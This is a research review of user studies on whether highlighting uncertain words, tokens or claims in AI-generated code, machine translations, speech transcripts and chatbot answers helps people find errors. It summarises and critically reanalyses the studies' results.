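*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes nine workshops with 43 employees of an international technology company, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. One of the mock-ups they saw had a wavy underline beneath lines that the model was unsure of. Participants thought this would guide their attention to poor code, but they also asked to see the alternatives the model had considered and the reason for its doubt. Some wanted several levels of warning, or to know whether the doubt concerned correctness or speed. Others wanted to run just the doubtful piece of code, or to have the tool ask them a question to resolve the doubt.

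After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed their 30 participants more designs. Several findings agree with those from the workshops, but programmers who had just worked with highlights were more concerned about clutter.

- A single confidence score for the whole solution was unpopular, because it doesn't help anyone find the error.
- Nearly everyone rejected exact percentages, which they had no time to interpret. Many liked darker and lighter shading, which would tell them where to start in a long program.
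- They saw little use in alternatives for single tokens, since retyping a token is quick. Alternatives for a whole line or block appealed to them more.
- Highlights that changed by themselves as people typed seemed distracting. Participants would rather press a button to update them.
- They wanted control over how many highlights appeared, and an explanation of each one. If the model was very unsure, some preferred to see no suggestion at all.

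These are opinions about pictures, not results from working tools. Of the three versions, thirteen participants ranked the edit model first, nine plain output and eight generation probability, but their comments suggest that they were mainly ranking the code rather than the highlights. One placed the edit model last "by a long shot" because another version had supplied Python that worked. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Generation Probabilities are Not Enough*, describes the edit model as "strongly preferred", which is more than the final ranking supports.

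### Newer coding tools

Codex made errors that a current model would seldom make, such as answering a Python exercise in another language. The errors that remain in newer code are less likely to stop it from running. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) studied one kind, security weaknesses in working code. Participants' programs passed all the functional tests in 70 of 72 attempts, so the tests did not reveal security weaknesses.

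HiLDe, an extension for a popular code editor, addresses the two faults of generation probability that the earlier experiment exposed. In pilot tests, a plain measure of the model's uncertainty highlighted too many harmless choices, such as variable names, and missed insecure functions that are common in the training data. HiLDe therefore also has the model complete the line from each alternative token, and a second, smaller model classifies the change as significant, minor or incorrect and rates its importance. Choices with only minor alternatives lose their highlight, usually leaving a handful. When the user opens one, HiLDe shows the alternatives with a short explanation of each.

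For example, the model suggests a quick method of scrambling passwords before storing them. HiLDe highlights the method's name, and the programmer sees that another method, scrypt, would make stolen passwords much harder to crack. If the programmer selects scrypt, HiLDe rewrites the rest of the code to match.

Eighteen people, mostly graduate students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and offered up to five complete alternatives. The researchers did not tell participants to focus on security.

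| | Ordinary assistant | HiLDe | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses per person | 3.89 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 36 | 76 | <0.001 |
| Seconds per task | 396 | 515 | 0.053 |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in the solution (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

The participants left 31% fewer weaknesses and took about twice as long over each suggestion. None of the five workload questions showed a significant difference, although three people found the highlighting and the extra choices overwhelming at times. Participants remained confident in code that still had more than two weaknesses on average. In one task, the program had to refuse files outside a permitted folder. Participants often accepted an alternative from HiLDe that closed one way around the check, but none of them blocked links that point outside the folder.

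The number of weaknesses fell significantly, so this is better evidence than the Codex experiment that token-level help can reduce errors. But the comparison changed the highlights, the alternatives and the explanations together, so it can't isolate the effect of highlights. Most of the reduction may have come from the written explanations of why one method is safer. Anaya González and colleagues also adjusted their instructions to the software to bring out security choices, and picked tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code. Any gain from this setup would not carry over to ordinary programming.

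Marks may also make reviewers spend longer on code without reading it more closely. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed Python files. A coloured label marked some passages as AI-generated, though people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for the most complex one. But their eyes did not make shorter jumps from point to point, which would have been a sign of closer reading. Many reviewers nevertheless said they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly.

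The label showed where the code came from, not how doubtful it was. It also included the instruction supposedly given to the AI, which some reviewers used as documentation. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found. Their result still gives reason for caution about studies of highlights that measure only time or attention, since a reader can spend longer on a marked passage without reading it more closely.

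Programmers now also review changes that AI agents make to many files at once, where shading single tokens may be too fine. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners to develop a design that marks the risk of each file and then of each line, so that a reviewer can decide which file to open first. In a survey of 43 people who watched an animation of the design, 63% expected reviewing with it to take less effort than with their current tools. No one has measured whether it does, or how many errors reviewers find with it. *TokenScope* (2026) describes a tool that groups token uncertainty by program structure, which could supply marks at several of these levels. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), on developers' awareness of security, recommends that assistants flag their assumptions where misplaced trust would do the most harm.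 Deciding where to do so depends on the harm an error would cause as well as its probability, and neither kind of highlight in the Codex experiment reflected that harm.

A tool can also use token uncertainty without showing it to the programmer. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) describes software that finds the most uncertain tokens in a proposed fix and rewrites the code from those points on. If assistants routinely did this before showing their code, highlighting uncertain tokens would reveal few of the remaining errors.

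## Correcting translations and speech transcripts with doubtful words highlighted

People who correct machine translations, a job called *post-editing*, can't run tests as programmers can, so they must compare each sentence with the original. Highlighting doubtful words might speed up that comparison or draw attention to errors that read smoothly. Errors in speech transcripts are also hard to notice, because a wrongly recognised word is often a real word that fits the sentence.

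### The QE4PE experiment

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied highlighting with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 corrected machine translations from English, half into Italian and half into Dutch. Six others prepared one type of highlight, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

The texts were social media posts and abstracts of biomedical papers, which the researchers translated with NLLB, an open model from Meta. They chose documents in which a detector had flagged between 3 and 20 passages but no more than 30% of the words, so that translators would have errors to find but not too many highlights. In the main task, each translator corrected 325 short passages, about 6,800 English words, in a simple web editor that recorded every keystroke and had no spell-checker or glossary. A highlight disappeared as soon as the translator edited the word.

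Each translator worked in one of four conditions:

- **Plain output.**
- **Uncertainty highlights.** The software ran the translation model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and highlighted the words whose probability varied most between runs.
- **Trained-detector highlights.** These came from XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- **Oracle highlights.** Three other professionals per language had already corrected the same translations. The software highlighted text that at least two of them had changed, and marked it as more serious if all three had.

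After a warm-up, the researchers ranked the translators by speed and put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each condition for each of the two languages, so each condition had six people.

The oracle condition tests whether highlighting helps when the highlights are accurate. If translators do well with the oracle but badly with the two automatic methods, developers need better detectors. If they do no better with the oracle than with plain output, better detectors are unlikely to help, and the problem lies in the task or in how the interface displays uncertainty.

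But oracle highlights, like the edit model for code, come from other people's corrections of the same text. Good translators often choose different wordings, so the highlights are not a list of true errors. On an agreement measure with a maximum of 1, a single oracle translator's edits scored about 0.54 against the consensus of the three. The uncertainty method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, XCOMET scored 0.16 and 0.19, and generation probability scored about 0.1.

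### Speed

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Those who were faster than others in the warm-up stayed faster regardless of highlighting. Sarti and colleagues' statistical model of editing time explained 93% of the variation, but only 41% without the identities of the translator and the passage.

The effect of highlights on speed also depended on the subject of the text. After the main task, everyone corrected a few more documents without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. Two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with them, some by up to three times. The researchers suggest that a highlighted medical term leads translators to check terminology, while a highlighted awkward phrase in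 a post prompts a quick fix. The comparison is rough because the biomedical texts without highlights totaled only about 260 words.

The results for the two languages are harder to interpret. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights made translators into Italian edit significantly faster and had little effect for Dutch. However, their model predicts editing time, and its terms for highlighted Italian text are positive, which would mean slower work. Slower work would also fit the editing data better, since the translators into Italian changed much more text.

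### Edits inside and outside the highlights

To find out whether highlights caused edits, the researchers checked how often translators who saw no highlights changed the same characters. The table shows the share of characters that translators changed. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from the ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| | Inside highlights | Same characters, plain output | Outside highlights | Same characters, plain output |
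|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, oracle | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |

Even without seeing the highlights, translators changed the marked characters more often than the rest, so all three methods found some text that needed work. The two automatic methods did not differ significantly in how well they predicted edits, even though XCOMET was trained on human judgments. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that methods based on model uncertainty have untapped potential and that trained detectors have weaknesses when annotators disagree.

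Highlights seem to have made the Italian translators edit both marked and unmarked text more, so they don't appear to have neglected unmarked areas as readers in the mammogram studies did. The Dutch translators with highlights changed about as much of the marked text as those without, but less of the rest, as we would expect if they relied on the highlights.

The researchers suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast, but the Dutch pattern may come from a single translator. Of the three who corrected plain Dutch output, one changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text. The other two changed 2% and 10% of the biomedical text, and 7% and 18% of the social media text. Without the first translator, the plain-output averages would be about 6% for biomedical text and 13% for social media text, close to the 8 to 9% and 10 to 13% of the groups with highlights,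 and the apparent reliance in Dutch would largely disappear.

### Quality and planted errors

The 12 judges marked the errors in the original machine translation and every corrected version of 148 randomly sampled passages, then scored each version from 0 to 100. Post-editing raised the scores substantially in all conditions, and the conditions differed little, although output without highlights seemed to do somewhat worse on social media posts.

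The differences in error counts are larger. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the main texts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and missing negations.

| | Machine translation | Plain output | Uncertainty | Trained detector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left, Italian | 150 | 98 | 119 | 99 | 44 |
| of which major | 55 | 19 | 42 | 28 | 6 |
| Errors left, Dutch | 134 | 101 | 84 | 134 | 120 |
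| of which major | 39 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |
| Planted errors highlighted | – | – | 100% | 62% | 65% |
| Planted errors edited | – | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |

Translators given oracle highlights, which were based on professional corrections, left fewer than half as many errors in Italian as those with plain output, but more errors in Dutch. Across both languages, translators left 199 errors with plain output and 164 with oracle highlights. The automatic highlights did not reduce the total, with 203 errors for uncertainty highlights and 233 for the trained detector. Each figure comes from three translators, so one careless or careful person could change the order.

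The results for the planted errors were more favourable to highlighting. All three groups with highlights edited 16 to 20 percentage points more of these errors than the group with plain output. The planted errors were unambiguous, whereas many errors in the general count were matters of style on which translators could reasonably disagree.

The paper lists which planted errors each method highlighted, so the effect of highlighting can be compared on marked and unmarked errors. The trained detector highlighted six of the 13 errors in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights edited these six errors 78% of the time, compared with 61% for translators with plain output. For the three errors it highlighted in neither language, the rates were 36% and 39%. These are rough calculations from a few translators and a few errors, but they show a gain on marked errors and no clear loss on unmarked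 ones.

Translators still left some highlighted errors uncorrected. The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but its users edited no more of them than users of the trained detector, which highlighted only 62%. One planted error reversed the finding that there were no significant differences in patients' principal diagnoses. Half of the translators with plain output corrected it, compared with only a third of those with uncertainty highlights.

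In the questionnaire, most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which doesn't fit the results on planted errors. The translators found the highlights, including the oracle highlights, fairly accurate but not useful. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and only one person in the oracle group said that the highlights had made the work faster and easier.

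### How accurate highlights would have to be

In an earlier experiment, *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tried to find the accuracy at which highlights start to help translators. They had 16 professional translators and one translation student correct 32 Wikipedia sentences that a machine had translated from English into German.

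The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 50%. If precision rises to 90% while recall stays at 50%, F1 rises only to 64%, so a detector must do well on both to get a high score. The best detectors of the time reached about 60 to 63%.

One set of highlights came from a real detector with an F1 of 63.5%. To simulate better detectors, the researchers started from the correct label for each word and introduced errors, more often for nouns and other kinds of word that real detectors tend to misjudge. They aimed for F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%. Every participant worked with all four levels.

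| F1 of highlights | Helpfulness (1–9) |
|---|---|
| 63.5% (real detector) | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3.25 |
| 85% | 7 |
| 95% | 8 |

Participants also worked faster as the highlights improved, and their translations came closer to the reference version, though the difference in speed between 85% and 95% was not significant. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that detectors need an F1 of at least 80% to support post-editing. The study did not test highlights at 80%, so that figure is an estimate between the second and third levels.

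The experiment also had no condition without highlighting. The researchers left it out to keep a complicated design manageable, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether any level of highlighting is better than none.

The quality measure is also questionable. It counted the edits needed to turn each participant's translation into one reference translation, and the simulated highlights came from labels that already recorded which words were wrong. More accurate highlights would steer people towards the reference even if their own wording was just as good. Human judgments would also be useful here because, in QE4PE, human judges saw large improvements in biomedical texts where an automatic quality score showed none.

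Sarti and colleagues' data suggest that an F1 score of 80% may be out of reach for ordinary translation. Their oracle highlights, which were based on agreement among professionals, matched the edits that other professionals made with an F1 of between 28% and 46%. These scores are not directly comparable with Shenoy and colleagues', because they were calculated over characters rather than words. Still, if even oracle highlights predict edits so poorly, no detector is likely to reach 80%.

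Shenoy and colleagues also compared two colour schemes. One marked every word either red or green, and the other used a gradient meant to show how sure the software was. Participants preferred the gradient at the two higher levels of accuracy. But for all the simulated detectors, the researchers had picked the shade at random within the red or green range, so it added no information about how likely a word was to be wrong. The researchers suggest that the preference may reflect a feeling of control, but it isn't evidence that graded highlights help people find errors.

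### Doubtful words in speech transcripts

Speech recognition software gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an interface can underline the words with low scores. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, trace this idea back to at least 1997. The few experiments they review since then had discouraging results. A 2004 study of dictation software showed how hard it was to choose the score below which a word should be marked. In a 2006 study of voicemail transcripts, highlighting made corrections slightly more accurate but left editing speed unchanged. Other researchers highlighted the high-confidence words in captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Readers liked the idea but then found the highlights neither useful nor disruptive.

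Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, compared transcripts with and without shaded red underlining of low-confidence words. Overall, the underlining made people neither faster nor more accurate at detecting errors. Relative to plain transcripts, people found errors significantly more often when the software had underlined them, and less often when it had not.

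Speech recognisers have changed fundamentally since then, so Kuhn and colleagues tested nine current ones, including Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's Whisper, on 90 three-minute English recordings. They compared every transcript with a correct version and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score for each transcript. The table shows six of the nine recognisers.

| Recogniser | Words wrong | Average best threshold | Precision | Recall |
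|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 49% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 55% | 59% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |

Roughly half of the underlined words would be correct, and roughly half of the errors would have no underline. These figures are optimistic, because in a real interface the threshold has to be set before the errors are known. Kuhn and colleagues also left out words that the recogniser had dropped, which have no score.

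The scores rank words fairly well. When a wrong word is paired with a right one, the wrong word gets the more doubtful score 68 to 87% of the time, compared with the 61% that Gros and Devanbu measured for GPT-4o's token probabilities on lines of code. As in the earlier 1,000-word example, precision is low mainly because errors are rare.

The researchers then asked 36 native German speakers from several universities to correct three Whisper transcripts, in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Each person used three versions of the editor. The first showed plain output. The second underlined about 4% of the words, using a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms. The third underlined 13 to 21% of the words, using a threshold of 0.99. Participants corrected the text while the recording played and could not replay it.

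Participants removed 47% of the errors with plain output, 48% with underlining at the balanced threshold and 45% with underlining at the high threshold. The differences were not significant. Because the recording set the pace, the experiment can't show whether underlining would save time for someone working at their own speed.

The high threshold may not have helped because it underlined too many correct words for participants to check in the time they had. A three-minute recording in this collection has about 466 words, so a transcript with 6% errors contains about 28 errors. A threshold that underlines 13 to 21% of the words marks 61 to 98 of them. Even if those included every error, more than half would be false alarms, and the participant would have about three minutes to deal with them all while listening. The balanced threshold marked only about 19 words, so it must have missed at least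 nine errors.

With the balanced threshold, the odds that participants changed an error were 2.6 times higher if it was underlined. With the high threshold, the difference was not significant. So moderate underlining seems to have affected where people made corrections without raising the number of errors they removed. There are no separate figures for the same errors in plain output, so the underlined ones may also have been easier to notice even without underlining.

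Eighteen participants preferred the balanced threshold, 16 preferred plain output and four preferred the high threshold. Two people apparently named more than one favourite. Of the 16 who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

### Checking speech by ear

People who are blind, driving or using a smart speaker can't see an underline. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) tested software that changed how it read doubtful results aloud. Forty-eight people recruited online each spoke 40 short phrases. Google's recogniser transcribed each phrase, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. Participants then said whether it matched the phrase they had been given and, if not, where the errors were.

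The voice normally spoke at 200 words per minute. In one condition it always slowed to 140. In the other two, it either slowed down or played a one-second beep beforehand if the confidence score for the whole phrase was below 0.93. In a pilot test, this threshold had flagged 85% of the phrases with errors and 25% of those without.

| | Normal speed | Always slow | Slow when doubtful | Beep when doubtful |
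|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases judged correctly | 80% | 76% | 85% | 79% |
| Common words only | 85% | 84% | 91% | 83% |
| With unusual words or names | 76% | 69% | 80% | 76% |
| Seconds to listen and answer | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Found errors easy to identify | 94% | 92% | 86% | 92% |

Slowing the voice only for doubtful results gave the best accuracy and added just 7% to the time. Nowrin and Vertanen emphasise a significant relative improvement of 12%, but that is over the voice that always spoke slowly. The voice at normal speed is the equivalent of plain output, and the improvement over it was five percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.1). The beep gave the same information as the selective slowing but had no benefit, perhaps because it warned the listener without making the sentence easier to hear.

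Participants were also much better at detecting that something was wrong than at finding the error. Across all conditions, they located 49% of the errors, including 62% of missing words but only 2% of words that the recogniser had added. The accuracy figures cover phrases both with and without errors, so they don't show whether selective slowing helped people catch errors or kept them from rejecting correct phrases. Selective slowing was also the version that the fewest people found easy, though the ratings did not differ significantly.

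### What an editor gains who reads every word

Translators and transcript editors have to deliver the whole text, so they read all of it whatever the software highlights. This limits how much time highlights can save. Translators come across errors as they read, whereas a programmer whose test fails has to search for the cause, and highlights can shorten that search.

Suppose a translator needs 30 minutes to compare a long translation with the original and 10 minutes to repair it. If the software adds 60 highlights, and half are false alarms that each take five seconds to dismiss, the translator spends an extra two and a half minutes on them. The highlights save time overall only if they shorten the comparison and repairs by more than that.

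Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In QE4PE, two kinds of highlight overlapped by only 15 to 39%, yet translators agreed on about 73% of the characters they edited, on average, whichever highlights they saw. Some said they disregarded the highlights and checked each sentence because the software had missed errors.

Shenoy and colleagues' participants did work faster as the highlights improved, but the interface coloured apparently correct words green as well as doubtful ones red, so participants could also see which words to pass over. When the highlights had an F1 of 95%, a translator could save time by reading the green words less closely. Shenoy and colleagues argue that blind trust can't explain the speed gains, because the translations also improved. But they measured that improvement by closeness to the reference translation, which the highlights pointed towards.

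People who read every word can still miss errors. The professionals with plain output edited only 44% of the planted errors, so highlights had plenty of room to improve accuracy even if they could not save time. The best evidence in these studies that highlights can improve accuracy is that translators edited more of the planted errors with them. Kuhn and colleagues' participants also left about half of the errors in place, but they were working under time pressure, and a highlight gave them one more thing to look at.

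Marking whole sentences can save time in a different way, by helping translators decide before reading a machine translation whether to correct it or translate from scratch. Shenoy and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Marco Turchi and others that used red or green labels to indicate which to do. The labels saved a significant amount of time, but only for sentences of five to 20 words whose machine translation needed more than minimal correction.

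Translation companies also use automatic quality scores to sort machine translations, as Sarti and colleagues note. If a company sends only the doubtful passages to a translator, it saves the time spent reading the rest. But errors in passages with good scores will then reach the client unchecked, so the company needs a detector with much higher recall than any method in the translation and transcript studies achieved on ordinary errors.

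## Checking AI answers with doubtful claims highlighted

Someone who asks an AI system a factual question often has nothing to compare the answer with, whereas a translator can check a translation against the original and a programmer can run the code. "The Channel Tunnel opened in 1984" is a plausible sentence, and rereading it won't show that the date is wrong. The reader has to look elsewhere, so a highlight helps only if it prompts a check and the check gives the right answer.

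A rough formula shows how these conditions combine. Let r be recall, c the share of highlighted errors that readers check, c₀ the share of the same errors that they would check in plain output, and s the share of checks that lead to the right answer. Highlighting then raises the share of errors corrected by about

r × (c − c₀) × s

Suppose the software highlights half of the errors, readers check 60% of those instead of 20%, and three out of four checks correct the error. Readers then correct 15 more errors in every 100 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75). If readers would have checked anyway, or if their checks fail, highlighting adds almost no corrections, even with an excellent detector. This calculation leaves out the unmarked errors that readers may check less often and the right answers they change because of false alarms.

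### Choosing a car with an AI search tool

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people chose vehicles for a delivery business. Each task offered two SUVs, and the correct choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so the answer depended on four measurements.

The experiment with 90 people shows how people check AI answers without highlights. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and each made five choices. Some used a search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences, gave no sources and did not remember earlier queries. The last choice always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 often gave this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down,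 which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Accuracy, four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy, 4Runner choice | 93% | 47% |
| Overall experience (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People using the AI tool took half as long as those using the search engine and enjoyed the work more, but fewer than half of them got the 4Runner question right. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

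Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question about the 4Runner choice. Of these, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted in the task's question word for word. The seven who got a correct answer had mostly rephrased it. Another 10 people asked two questions, and four of them got it wrong. The remaining 11 asked at least four, enough to look up each measurement separately, and all chose correctly. Spatharioti and colleagues found that nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. This means c₀ in the formula was zero, so a highlight could have helped a lot.

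### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In the highlighting experiment, 120 people each made three choices with an AI tool. One group saw plain output, another saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. The software coloured a number red if its generation probability was 50% or less. It used only the probability of the token before the decimal point, such as the "47" in 47.2, or of the digits after the point for numbers below one. Only measurements could be coloured, so harmless choices of wording, which had caused many false alarms in code, could not trigger a highlight.

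The researchers used GPT-3, an older model, because OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for GPT-3.5. They put the true measurements in a hidden prompt for every query except the first in the third choice. For that query the model had to rely on its training, and it often gave wrong figures with low confidence. Anyone who asked again got answers based on the true measurements.

| | Plain output | Red only | Red and green |
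|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, third choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries, third choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Queries, first two choices | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reliability of results (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search experience (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of colouring roughly doubled accuracy on the misleading choice, and both gains were statistically significant. Accuracy on the first two choices was high in all three groups. Ratings tended to favour plain output, which led to the most errors, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

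The gain came mainly from follow-up queries. In the plain-output group, 19 people began the second and third choices by asking for the whole comparison at once. Only two of them made a meaningful follow-up query, and all 19 got the third choice wrong. In the two groups with colour, 31 people began the third choice that way, and 15 of them followed up. Only five of 24 did so on the second choice, where the answer was right.

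These numbers fit the formula fairly well. The software marked nearly every staged error, and a second query nearly always gave the right figures, so r and s were both close to 1. The share of people who checked rose from about 11% to 48%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 37 percentage points. The measured gains, which include people who asked other kinds of questions, were 27 and 32 points. About half of the people who asked for the whole comparison did not follow up, although checking took one more query.

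Both groups with colour also spent longer on the third choice than the plain-output group. The group with red and green was slightly slower on the first two choices as well (p = 0.04), but the group with only red showed no detectable delay on those choices.

As with the edit model for code, the experiment tested nearly ideal highlights. The researchers arranged for the wrong answer to have low confidence and the right ones to have high confidence, so there were few misses or false alarms. Asking the same tool again is also a poor check outside this experiment, because models often repeat their mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found when they sampled many answers from one model.

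The result comes from a single question, with about 40 people in each group. The five-point difference between the two kinds of colouring is about two people, too few to show that green helped. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a wrong number is green. Participants earned a fixed fee with no bonus for accuracy. Spatharioti and colleagues accept that other incentives might change the total amount of overreliance, but they expect the differences between groups to hold.

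### Medical questions marked by word, step or whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues, whose word scores came up earlier, tested highlights without arranging for the errors to have low confidence. Their experiment is also the most direct comparison of *granularity*, the size of the unit each uncertainty signal covers. They recruited 275 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, which left 192. Participants had to have a degree and could not have a medical job.

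Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions about medicine with the help of written answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong. The answers cited sources that participants could open, and a Google search box stood beside each one. The text was the same for everyone, but each group of 48 saw a different display:

- Plain output.
- Word-level marks, the red shading described earlier.
- Step-level marks, a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. The claim and each argument had its own percentage of uncertainty.
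- A single bar with one percentage for the whole answer.

| | Plain output | Word | Step | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

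No display improved accuracy, and the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took either. Participants scored above the 50% they would have gotten by agreeing with every answer, but all four groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI compared with plain output. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the marks made people more accepting without helping them tell good answers from bad. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such marks offer "local reassurance". Most words in a shaded paragraph carry little or no red, and readers may take that as approval. This would be reliance in the sense of the alarm studies, but the evidence is a single result, close to the significance threshold, among many comparisons. Some participants described the shading as a guide to what needed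 checking, while others called it visual noise.

The step-level diagram discouraged checking. People who saw it opened a source on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for plain output. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. People apparently treated the diagram as a check, although the same model had generated both the argument and the uncertainty scores.

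The step-level diagram may have cut mainly the searches that would have confirmed a correct answer. People who saw it searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, a significant difference that the plain-output group did not show. But the diagram saved no measurable time, and the more selective searching did not lead to more correct answers.

The whole-answer score and the step-level diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. That could be good, since people in every group were overconfident, but they didn't reject more of the wrong answers.

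Granularity alone can't explain these differences, because the scoring method and the display changed with it. Word scores came from generation probabilities, while step and whole-answer scores came from the model's stated confidence. The researchers argue that each level calls for its own method in practice, and they compared the displays side by side to remove obvious conflicts between the scores. The experiment is therefore a good test of three realistic designs, but a weaker test of whether marking words is better than marking steps.

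### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each group in the medical experiment had 192 opportunities to reject a wrong answer. With that many, the experiment would probably have detected a gain as large as the 27 points in the car experiment.

Villavicencio and colleagues point to poor uncertainty estimates, since models are often overconfident when they are wrong. This may be true of the word-level scores, because the words that follow from an early mistake can all be probable. But the whole-answer scores, which the table shows for seven of the eight questions, were fairly informative.

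| Question | AI's answer | Correct answer | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the drug dupilumab get US approval for asthma before chronic sinusitis? | No | Yes | 87% |
| Is there more antihistamine in Benadryl than in Rhinocort? | No | Yes | 75% |
| Is spironolactone approved in the US for treating acne? | Yes | No | 55% |
| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill? | Yes | No | 42% |
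| Is uveitis (eye inflammation) a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis? | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Is fever a common symptom of jock itch? | No | No | 21% |
| Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles? | No | No | 7% |

Three of the four wrong answers in the table had higher uncertainty scores than every right answer. A reader who looked nothing up and reversed every answer with more than 50% uncertainty would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%. The people who saw the scores averaged 62% over all eight questions. Seven questions are too few to show that the scores are reliable in general, but a weak signal can't fully explain why this group did no better than the group with plain output. Some participants said they didn't understand how the software calculated the scores, which may be why they didn't use them.

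A more important difference is that the medical answers were much harder to check. In the car experiment, a second query gave the true measurements in the same format within seconds. But doctors often prescribe spironolactone for acne even though it isn't specifically approved for that use, so a quick search confirms that the drug treats acne and can easily suggest that the AI was right. A search for Ocella and blood clots likewise finds many warnings about a side effect that is serious but not common. Some of the links in the AI's answers were also broken or irrelevant. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that prompting people to think critically is not enough in complex fields if they can't understand what they find.

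The two groups of participants also differed in how often they checked plain answers. Those with plain medical answers opened a source on more than half of the questions, partly because the sources and search box were prominent and partly because many of them expected AI systems to make mistakes. Few people with plain answers about cars followed up at all. In the formula, c₀ was high for the medical questions and close to zero for the 4Runner, so highlights had less room to increase checking on the medical questions.

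The highlights also differed in how clearly they showed people what to check. A red "47.2" beside the words "cargo space" gave the reader an almost ready-made search query. In a medical answer, the error was in the yes or no, and a reader who saw a paragraph with some words in red still had to work out which claim to look up. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can only judge their relative importance. The most helpful next experiment would keep the same highlights and change only how hard the answers are to check.

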